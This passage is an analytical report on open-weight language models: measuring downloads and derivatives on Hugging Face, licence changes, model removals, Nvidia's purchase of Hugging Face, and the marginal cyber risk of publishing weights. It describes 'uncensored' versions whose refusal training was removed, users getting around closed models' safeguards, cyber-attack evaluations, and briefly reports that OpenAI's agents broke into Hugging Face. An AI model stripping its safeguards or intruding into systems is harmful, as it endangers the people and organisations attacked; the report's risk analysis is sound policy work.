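The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests advanced AI models, made a more careful claim in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January, and cited this as evidence that the use of Chinese models was growing.

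A rise of that size means almost eleven times as many downloads, but it is less striking given the starting point. DeepSeek had published V3 only at the end of December 2024, and R1 came out on 20 January 2025, so almost any count that begins around then will show enormous growth. A percentage also doesn't show how many downloads there were. DeepSeek's total passed Mistral's only in January 2026, at 128 million, and remained a small fraction of Qwen's.

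CAISI's broader conclusion was still sound, because other evidence supports it. DeepSeek's large share of OpenRouter's tokens in June 2025 cannot have come from test scripts fetching configuration files. But the growth figure could not show how many Americans used DeepSeek's models or whether any of them worked in sensitive jobs, which a security agency would most want to know.

### Inferences that hold

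Downloads work best for ranking models of similar size and age on the same platform. Such models attract roughly similar automated traffic and are served through providers to a similar extent, so much of the error cancels out. Comparisons are also better between models in the same file format, because the Hub counts GGUF files differently. Quirks in the counter still make a difference of less than a factor of two weak evidence for ranking one model above another, but GLM-5.3's lead over K2-Horizon is clearly large enough to trust.

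Comparing one model's downloads over time is also reasonable, as long as the counting rule stays the same and the launch rush is over. Kimi K2.5's daily downloads more than tripled between its first and third months. Some of the increase could come from new automated tests, but such tests usually appear after at least a few programmers have adopted the model.

Claims about whole countries are most reliable when several measures agree. Downloads, derivatives and tokens all show the rise of Chinese language models, and each measure has different flaws. A claim based on downloads alone, such as a precise national share, is much less reliable.

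A low download count is weaker evidence of low use than it seems, at least for a very large model. MiMo-V2-Flash had few downloads but processed a great many tokens for users. Before concluding that nobody uses such a model, one should check whether inference providers offer it and how much traffic they report.

Even a modest download count shows that a developer no longer controls a model's distribution. Some of K2-Horizon's 1,200 downloads were probably only requests for its configuration file, but if IFM withdrew the model, a single person with a complete set of weights could publish it again.

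## Tracing copies, modified versions and removals

People commonly republish other developers' models on the Hub, with or without changes. A popular release can have tens of thousands of derivatives, and most of their publishers never tell the original developer. Anyone who wants to withdraw a model, enforce its licence or find out how people have changed it must first trace those versions.

### How one release becomes thousands of repositories

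The dataset *hf derivatives monthly* sorts derivatives by type for the twenty organisations with the most. Alibaba's Qwen models rank first, with 134,553 derivatives.

| Type | What the repository holds | Qwen derivatives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Only the changes, which need the original model to work | 94,320 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model | A complete set of retrained parameters | 28,908 | 21% |
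| Quantised version | A complete set, stored with fewer bits | 9,564 | 7% |
| Other | Not stated | 1,761 | 1% |

Adapters are common because they are small and cheap to make. In the usual method, called LoRA, the publisher leaves each original matrix unchanged, trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to it. Fully fine-tuning one 7,168 by 2,048 matrix, the size DeepSeek-V3 uses in its experts, changes 14.7 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 has one matrix of 7,168 by 16 and another of 16 by 2,048, which together hold about 147,000 numbers, or 1 percent as many.

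The dataset lists no merges for any of the twenty organisations, which can't be right. A merge combines the parameters of two or more models with the same design, often by averaging them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hub has many merges and that they were about 35 times as common among language models as among image models. The Hub also has many mirrors, which are unaltered copies under another account's name.

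Modified versions of a model can be modified again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 models back to IBM's Granite 3.1. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen quantised. The other 128 descended from two of the five fine-tuned models. This family had five generations, while the longest chains on the Hugging Face Hub have nearly forty.

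### Where the base-model tag fails

Researchers build such family trees mainly from the base-model tag. The publisher names the parent in the model card, and the Hub turns this into a tag such as "base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen3-8B", which gives the parent and the type of change. Laufer and colleagues downloaded the tags of all 1.86 million models then on the Hub and used them to link the models into trees.

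The most common fault is a missing base-model tag. Fewer than 30 percent of models have a parent listed, according to Horwitz and colleagues. Some of the rest are originals, but many are not. One coding model uploaded in August 2026 has "qwen2.5" in its name and the tag "qwen2", which describes its design, but no base-model tag. A person can see where it came from, but a script that only follows base-model tags will treat it as an original.

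A correct tag can still lead to the wrong developer. For example, someone who adapted a Qwen model for phone chips correctly listed Unsloth's GGUF conversion as the parent, so a count of direct derivatives credits that version to Unsloth. This happens often enough to affect the rankings. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth third among all sources of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google, and many of the models counted for Unsloth are originally based on Qwen.

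Publishers also fill in the field inconsistently. The Hub recognises four types of relation between parent and child, but the dataset published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) has eleven values for relation type. No one checks that the named parent is the real one, so a publisher can name a famous model simply to appear in the list of derivatives on that model's page.

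Automated uploads inflate the trees even when every tag is accurate. In 2025 Gensyn, a project that trains models across many volunteers' computers, let participants' machines upload their fine-tuned copies of small Qwen models, and thousands appeared under names made of random words. To limit this, Interconnects counts only derivatives with more than five downloads. The filter removes a lot of abandoned uploads, but it also removes genuine ones in their first days and relies on the same noisy download counts as other measures.

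### Two counts of Qwen's derivatives

Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026. According to the passage that Constellation Research quotes, 180 to 210 new ones were uploaded each day in the first seven months of the year. In March, Hugging Face had put the total at more than 113,000. At about 200 a day, the increase would have taken more than six months, so either the March figure was already some weeks old or the counting method changed in between.

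Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000, which Fortune (2026) also reported, is about twice as high, but the difference may come from how models are counted. In the March report, the total rose to over 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen, whether or not it names a Qwen model as its parent. If the two counts kept the same ratio, the broader one would have reached about 270,000 by August. Repositories on Alibaba's own platform, ModelScope, could easily account for the rest. This explanation is a guess, because Alibaba has not explained its method.

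The narrower count misses fine-tuned models with no declared parent. The broader count includes many of them, but can also include models trained from scratch using Qwen's design. Neither count measures how many complete copies of Qwen exist, because most derivatives are adapters.

Counts of compressed copies also differ. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, three times the number of quantised versions in *hf derivatives monthly*. Growth since that older dataset cannot alone explain the gap, because Hugging Face's August total is only about 17,000 higher than the dataset's total for all types. The AI Wire's count probably includes conversions of Qwen models that other people fine-tuned.

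Conversion to GGUF has become routine. According to The AI Wire, the number of repositories labelled as GGUF grew by 464 percent in seven months, while the number labelled for the transformers library grew by 16 percent. By 14 August there were GGUF versions of models as large as Kimi K3, whose weights had come out eighteen days earlier. Once llama.cpp supports a new design, converting a model mostly takes disk space and time, since it requires no training.

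### Inferring parents from the weights

The weights themselves are evidence of where a model came from. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a child stays numerically close to its parent, while two models trained separately from random starting points do not resemble each other. Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance between models *i* and *j* as

D(i,j) = ‖w(i) − w(j)‖²

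where w(i) is the list of model *i*'s parameters. The formula takes the difference between each pair of matching parameters, squares it and adds up the results. To save time, they use a sample of just 100 neurons from each model.

A standard clustering program then sorts the models into families. Finding each model's parent within a family is harder, because distance alone doesn't show which of two similar models came first. Horwitz and colleagues add rules drawn from more than 400,000 documented links on the Hub. The parent has the earlier creation date in 99.73 percent of these links, so the program looks for parents only among older models. It also assumes that quantised versions have no children, which is true of 99.41 percent of them. Another rule distinguishes between snapshots of a single training run, where each model descends from the one before, and experiments that all start from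 the same parent.

They tested the method on three families whose links they already knew. The table gives the share of parents that each method identified correctly.

| Family | Atlas method | MoTHer, an earlier method using weights | Always guessing the parent with the most children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.9% | 32.8% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.4% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.1% | 50.5% | 36.8% |

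Much of the gain comes from the rules. Without the rule for quantised versions, the result for the Llama family falls to 36.6 percent, because a quantised copy is almost as similar to the models derived from the original as the original is.

Being right four times out of five is enough for mapping the Hub, but far too unreliable for accusing a particular publisher of hiding a model's origin. The test was also fairly easy, because its models were small, publishers had documented all the links, and the program took the parents of merged models from their model cards where it could. Publishers who don't name a model's parent may differ from those who do, especially if they omit it on purpose. For many legal questions, however, knowing a model's family is enough, and that is easier to establish than its exact parent.

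The method cannot detect that a model was trained on another model's answers. DeepSeek trained its six small R1 models on answers from R1, for example, but their weights are close to those of the Qwen and Llama models they started from, not to R1's.

### Licences and documentation

Many licences require anyone who redistributes a model to pass on its terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids some uses and requires publishers of derivatives to give recipients a copy of the licence. Laufer and colleagues compared the licence tags of 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found that the tags differed in about 48,000 pairs (14.98 percent). When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model had a different tag, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts how people use a model.

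They then looked for an ordering of the twenty most common licences that would explain the direction of the changes, and found one that fits 84 percent of them. As they say, it runs broadly from restrictive to permissive, but the Llama 3.3 licence comes after MIT and one non-commercial licence comes after Apache 2.0, although MIT and Apache 2.0 are more permissive.

A changed licence tag is not always a breach. Some licences allow a different licence for the new work, a developer may relicense its own model, and some publishers pick a tag without thinking. But a publisher can't remove the original developer's conditions by choosing a looser tag. If somebody tagged a version of Kimi K3 as MIT-licensed, a large company might start selling access to it without learning that it needed Moonshot's agreement.

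Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. When both parent and child have a model card, the child's is about half as long, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30 percent of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. A short card that links to a good parent card may be enough for a quantised version, but the missing detail matters for a fine-tuned model because the parent's safety tests no longer describe how the new model behaves.

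Even estimates of how many models have no card conflict. Horwitz and colleagues reported that more than 60 percent had none, but a few months later, in mid-2025, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 percent. New uploads can't explain the difference. If 600,000 of the 1.5 million earlier models had cards, and so did all of the roughly 360,000 added later, the total would be about 960,000, well short of the 1.25 million cards that Laufer and colleagues downloaded. The earlier study may have counted empty or automatic cards as missing.

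### Versions with safeguards removed

Most large developers train their models to refuse some requests, and other people publish versions altered to refuse less. The best count comes from Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which identified 8,608 repositories of such models. The 20 altered models Sokhansanj tested complied with 80 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with about 19 percent for unmodified models, so models labeled "uncensored" generally do refuse less.

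That is well under 1 percent of the Hub's repositories. The count overstates the number of distinct altered models, since over half of the repositories counted used the GGUF format, and one altered model can have a dozen conversions. But a search for words such as "uncensored" also misses models whose publishers don't advertise the change, so nobody knows the true total.

The labels also cover very different changes. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Few people outside China would call that removing a safeguard. A tracker should record the label in a model's title, what the publisher changed, and whether anyone has tested the result.

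In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5 percent of publishers accounted for more than 60 percent of downloads of altered models. Hugging Face could therefore make these models much less visible by acting against a few dozen accounts, though anyone determined to find one could still do so elsewhere.

### What a repository can control

A publisher can control who downloads a model by gating its repository on Hugging Face. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one by one, ask for details such as an employer's name, and later withdraw a user's access. By default, the publisher receives each applicant's username and email address. Hugging Face does not verify applicants' identities, so gating works better for getting people to accept terms than for keeping out those willing to lie.

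Hugging Face can also ask a publisher to change a repository, mark it as not suitable for all audiences, put it behind a gate, disable its downloads or delete it. It accepts copyright complaints and, as an American company, must obey US court orders. A disabled model can keep its page, with a notice in place of the files. This is more useful to researchers than deletion because the name, date and discussion survive.

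How much these powers achieve depends on whether anyone already has the files.

| Power | While the repository is the only source | Once others have complete copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Decides who can download | Decides only who can download from that page |
| Licence terms | Bind those who download | Still bind copy holders, but someone must find them |
| Warning label | Every visitor to the page can see it | Missing from other pages unless their owners add it |
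| Disabling or deletion | Ends access | Ends access through that page only |
| Request logs | Show which accounts took the files | Show earlier downloads, but not later sharing |

Gates often fail without anyone breaking the rules. Meta put Llama 3 behind a gate in April 2024, but its licence allows redistribution, and the developer group Nous Research soon offered an ungated copy on the same platform.

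Hugging Face could use its file checksums to automatically find or block exact copies of a removed model on its own servers. To find altered versions, it would need something like the weight comparison that Horwitz and colleagues propose. Neither method would cover copies on hard disks, private servers or platforms in other countries.

Download logs are the only tool a model host has that becomes more useful after a leak. If Hugging Face has kept them, it could still tell investigators which accounts or internet addresses downloaded a full set of weights before the removal. This would narrow the search for the first copies, but a downloader can pass the files on by torrent or by post, and Hugging Face would have no record of it.

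### Three removals

The clearest example of a very large model being removed is WizardLM-2, whose largest version had 141 billion parameters. A Microsoft team published it in April 2024 and took it down within about a day, saying it had accidentally skipped the required toxicity testing. People had already downloaded the weights, which carried an Apache 2.0 licence, before the removal. They uploaded them again under other accounts and converted them to GGUF, and inference providers sold access to the model through OpenRouter long afterwards.

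In June 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a 6-billion-parameter model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. The company then disabled downloads but left the page up with an explanation. Copies continued to circulate by torrent. The restrictions probably reduced casual use, since most people don't look for torrents, but no one has measured by how much.

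Deleting a model can affect the models built on it, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway published the model in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak, but then withdrew the request. In August 2024, Runway deleted the repository without giving a reason. Horwitz and colleagues found 3,038 broken references to it.

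Those broken links mattered most for adapters, which don't work without their parent model. Programs that loaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 by its old name also stopped working until somebody changed the address. But the model itself was easy to replace, and volunteers put up a mirror under a new account.

Such deletions are fairly common. Of the 33,870 models that Horwitz and colleagues identified as parents, 1,612 had been deleted, nearly one in twenty. They restored the missing Stable Diffusion entry to their map by hand, and they note that methods from earlier research can recover some deleted weights from models fine-tuned from them. A developer who wanted to remove a model completely would therefore have to consider the models derived from it as well as its copies.

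Deleting an account can also create a new danger, because someone else may be able to register its old name. In 2025 Unit 42, the security team of Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could use this to deliver a malicious model to software that still requested the deleted one by name. A platform that removes an account should at least prevent others from reusing its name.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

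On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that holds these powers. The price is about $12.93 billion, of which roughly $11.9 billion goes to investors and up to about $1 billion is for retaining staff, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

In The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that Hugging Face will continue to support open models "from every model builder", as well as different cloud companies and chipmakers. He also promises that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to build on the platform or run models through it. Critics replied that Nvidia could keep these promises and still arrange for models on the Hub to run fastest on its own chips.

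Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The report relies on two unnamed people, and the questions may not lead to any action. European regulators may also examine the deal.

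Huang's quoted promises cover who may use the platform and with what hardware. Tracking open-weight models depends just as much on the rules for counting downloads, the public API, and who may see the request logs. Nvidia trains and publishes its own models, so it would be measuring downloads for both itself and its competitors. It would also own records of who downloads models from its rivals, including AMD. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to misuse any of this, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it did, because only the Hub's servers receive the download requests.

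The sale changes less legally, since Hugging Face is already an American company subject to American courts. But Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell advanced chips abroad, so as Hugging Face's owner it might agree more readily if officials informally asked it to restrict a Chinese model.

Researchers can protect part of the record by keeping their own copies. Laufer and colleagues have published their snapshot of 1.86 million models with the tags and model cards, and Lambert and Brand save the Hub's public metadata every day. Anyone could use these archives to show that a model had disappeared, a licence had changed or an old download total no longer matched. However, the archives depend on the API staying open, and they contain descriptions of the models rather than the weights.

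## How publishing weights changes the risk

A company that sells access to a model can respond to misuse by closing accounts, filtering requests or withdrawing the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses these options for every copy other people hold. The case for caution has four premises: nobody can recall published weights, users can remove the safeguards, nobody can monitor what users do, and open-weight models will become capable enough to cause serious harm. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of this case and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

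As with newer open models, nobody could recall GPT-2 or monitor its use once its weights were published in 2019, but it could do very little harm. Most of the current debate is therefore about what open models can do and what people could already do without them.

### Recalling a model

WizardLM-2 was online for about a day, but copies lasted long after its removal. The claim that nobody can recall published weights is about as well supported as any in this debate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, counts this permanence as a benefit too, because providers cannot change or retire a model that people depend on.

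An attacker only needs a model that is good enough, which weakens another reply, that published models soon become obsolete. People can also improve an old model through post-training, the further training that follows the main stage. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and said that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai had its own data and computers for this, but anyone who holds published weights can try the same. A test on release day shows what a model can do that day, and the developer cannot take the model back if somebody later makes it more dangerous.

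### Safeguards and monitoring

AISI points out that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers of closed models also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A user who runs an open-weight model privately can leave these out.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users have found ways around closed models' safeguards and have sometimes removed them through paid fine-tuning. But a closed developer that learns of a workaround can block it for all its customers, while a developer that has published weights can only offer a new version and hope people switch.

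Safeguards can also stop the wrong people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the security team's requests for help in analysing the attack. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. (The Cato Institute, which also uses the episode to defend open models, wrongly names Claude as the attacker.)

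The premise about monitoring is true of private machines but too strong for very large models, which most people use through an inference provider. A provider knows which model it is running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with providers. A careful criminal would avoid them and rent a server. Monitoring is also limited when legitimate and malicious requests look alike. For example, a security team and an attacker might both ask a model to find the flaws in the same program.

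### Reaching dangerous capabilities

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. The evidence that open models are capable of helping attackers has become much stronger since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*).

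Some advocates of open models have had second thoughts. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who co-wrote the ATOM report, describes a run of critical flaws nicknamed "Black October" as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But disclosed flaws can also surge because defenders are using closed models to look for them, so the surge is weak evidence about open models in particular.

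### Marginal risk in six steps

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, other open models and existing tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating it, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. Epoch's Firefox test is a good example.

Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. An attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw, then attack people who still have the old version. GLM-5.3 produced attacks of this kind for six Firefox releases, and the victim would only have had to click once.

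| Step | Question | Applied to the Firefox test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | A criminal group with a few thousand dollars turns a fix into an attack |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this can happen without open models? | Experts can do it by hand, and closed models can help them |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Automatic updates, and other layers of security behind the browser |
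| 4. Marginal risk | What does the open model add? | It lowers the cost and the skill required, and nobody can cut off the user |
| 5. New defences | How easily can defenders adapt? | Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That criminals can match Epoch's researchers at a similar cost |

The marginal risk for a browser that updates itself seems real but fairly easy to reduce. It would be higher for hospital equipment or factory software, whose owners may take months to install a fix.

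Kapoor and colleagues were less concerned about their own cyber example, the automated search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers had long had other tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, and because defenders could use the models on their own systems, to which they have better access. They said they were assuming that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption is much less safe after two years of improvement.

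They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such images with image editors, but fine-tuned open models made it easy for people with no skill, and these models had already caused documented harm. The same release can therefore be harmless for one purpose and dangerous for another. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends evaluating and controlling specific high-risk capabilities rather than whole models.

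When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't be used to decide whether to publish a model, and that it covers only dangers somebody has thought of.

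### Choosing the baseline

Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. That is fair if one compares publishing a model with keeping the same model closed. It is not true of every release, because publishing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available for download. (Anthropic sells access to closed models.)

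Kimi K3 looks quite different depending on the comparison. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly before Moonshot published the weights. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
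|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws that gave full control over what code runs | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |

K3 was clearly better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, the best open model for them in June, but well behind the leading closed models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, only four publicly released closed models had completed it.

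But the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Attackers care about what a model will actually do for them. If a closed model refuses to help, a weaker open model that complies can add more risk than the two models' test scores suggest.

The baseline changes again when a closed developer restricts access to its best model. In November 2026 the testing company Vals compared models on two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* ("Almost free Chinese AI models rival the top American ones"), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, achieved about 81 percent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek open model achieved 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and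 the DeepSeek model achieved 21.

OpenAI restricts its model to a few approved partners, so DeepSeek's open weights give everyone much of an ability that only those partners would otherwise have. If OpenAI sold its model to everyone without safeguards, the weights would add little to what attackers could do. The restriction therefore raises the open model's marginal risk, though the model itself is unchanged. The open weights also make the restriction less effective. Such limits may work less well than developers expected, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* ("DeepSeek has drawn level with OpenAI's closed model on some network-hacking tasks"). The comparison covers only two simulated networks, but this reasoning doesn't depend on the exact scores.

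Using the previous open model as the baseline has a different weakness, because small increases can add up. A dozen releases could take the public from harmless tools to dangerous ones even if no single release looks serious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at release is not enough to determine how much harm can follow, partly because others can fine-tune the model, and proposes new evaluations after specified changes.

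The same framework reserves its most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed models of the time. Under that rule, the DeepSeek model in Vals' test would not get these checks, because it is slightly weaker than a system that hardly anyone can use. Comparing a release with what an attacker can already obtain would make more sense.

### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by checking how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score. Estimates from 2026 range from a little over three months to ten.

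| Measure | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Public benchmarks | Best open models | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks | Best open models | 8–10 |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
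| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The four-month figure comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The previous October, they had found an average lag of three months. The open models were 8 points behind on the index, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap*.

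Eight points is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the gap looks larger in points than in months. The gap in months measures how long ago closed models were at the open models' level, while the gap in points measures how far ahead they are now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that, on a different index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, when the best closed model had already reached 60.

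Scores for single models are also uncertain. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 points, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The top of that interval is above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.5.

The split between public and private benchmarks comes from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the people who run one of them, WeirdML. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached 4.3 months later. On this measure, the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since.

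Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so private tests probably measure the gap more accurately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports this. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had never published. Private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers often run open models through outside providers, whose set-ups can lower the scores, but CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro also puts the lag closer to the private benchmarks' estimate than to Epoch's average.

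### The lag on cyber tasks

AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could do to work that needs more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

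The second kind of test is a simulated network attack, with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model at the time. AISI's headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far V4-Pro trails closed models on long attacks.

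AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they have no defenders who might notice an intruder. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, which probably lowered their scores slightly. Even so, the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025.

AISI and CAISI gave no lag in months for Kimi K3. Their results were preliminary, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The newest estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Barry used Epoch's cyber index, which combines about 15 benchmarks, most of them on building attacks from known flaws, according to jc-aiwiki (2026). This does not show that the gap has widened since AISI's tests, because the two teams used different tasks.

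Individual tests can make open models look better than this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws that the security firm A Security had planted in web applications, more than any of the five closed models it was compared with. But those models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic. The test shows that open models are very good value for some security work, but it doesn't show that they have caught up with the strongest closed models.

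### What the lag gives defenders

If a closed developer shares a new model with defenders first, the defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model of similar ability. This head start lasts as long as the lag between closed and open models. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) says the gap between the "controllable frontier" and the "lawless openly diffused frontier" is shrinking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in this view, but AISI reaches much the same conclusion.

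The head start can be useful. From April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes as a step up over earlier models. According to a study summarised in a post that Mediafax reproduces, these organisations disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than expected from a comparison with Chinese technology firms. The gain was only about 40 percent against other large non-Chinese firms, and Anthropic had chosen the participants, so the true effect is probably nearer the smaller figure. A hospital or a town's water company has no such access and must wait for its suppliers to find the flaws, send out fixes and help install them. Each published fix may also show attackers where the flaw is.

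Past lags are an uncertain guide to how long the next head start will last because they cover only the levels that open models have already reached. Epoch figures summarised by jc-aiwiki put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, with an interval of three to thirteen months. If open models kept improving at the older pace, they would need roughly a year to match it, rather than four to seven months. Subtracting GLM-5.3's lag from its release date puts it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Yet Vals' November results suggest that an open model was already close to a newer restricted system on some tasks.

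The lag between closed and open models may also depend on copying. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the output of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If such copying explains much of how quickly open models catch up, restricting access to a closed model could lengthen the lag, because fewer outsiders could collect its answers.

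Defenders would be wise to plan for the shorter end of the range. An organisation that prepares for four months and gets twelve loses little, but the opposite mistake could be very damaging.

### Whether size is a safeguard

The hardware that Kimi K3 needs shuts out most casual users, but people with a modest budget have several ways round it.

The easiest way to run a large open-weight model is to pay a provider. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, yet AISI put the price of a network attack using 100 million tokens at $1.19. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Providers spread the cost of their machines over many customers, so each pays a small share. An attacker who uses a provider gives up some secrecy, but this protects the public only if the provider looks for misuse and closes the accounts involved.

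An attacker can avoid that problem by renting the hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud GPUs at 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, and checked its setup by reproducing the developer's own scores on two benchmarks. Stronger compression saves more memory but changes the model's answers more, as Unsloth's figures for K3 show. Renting enough hardware for an afternoon is affordable even for K3, and the cloud company normally sees that a customer is using its processors but doesn't see the prompts.

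Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. In August 2025 Epoch found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Publishing a large model can speed this up, because anyone can train smaller models on its answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, and the developer cannot stop them by closing their account. Models trained this way may do worse on unfamiliar problems than their benchmark scores suggest. Clark similarly thinks that open models in general sometimes generalise less well than the best closed ones.

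Removing safeguards from a very large model takes more hardware than running it. But only one person has to do it, since others can then download the altered version or use it through a provider.

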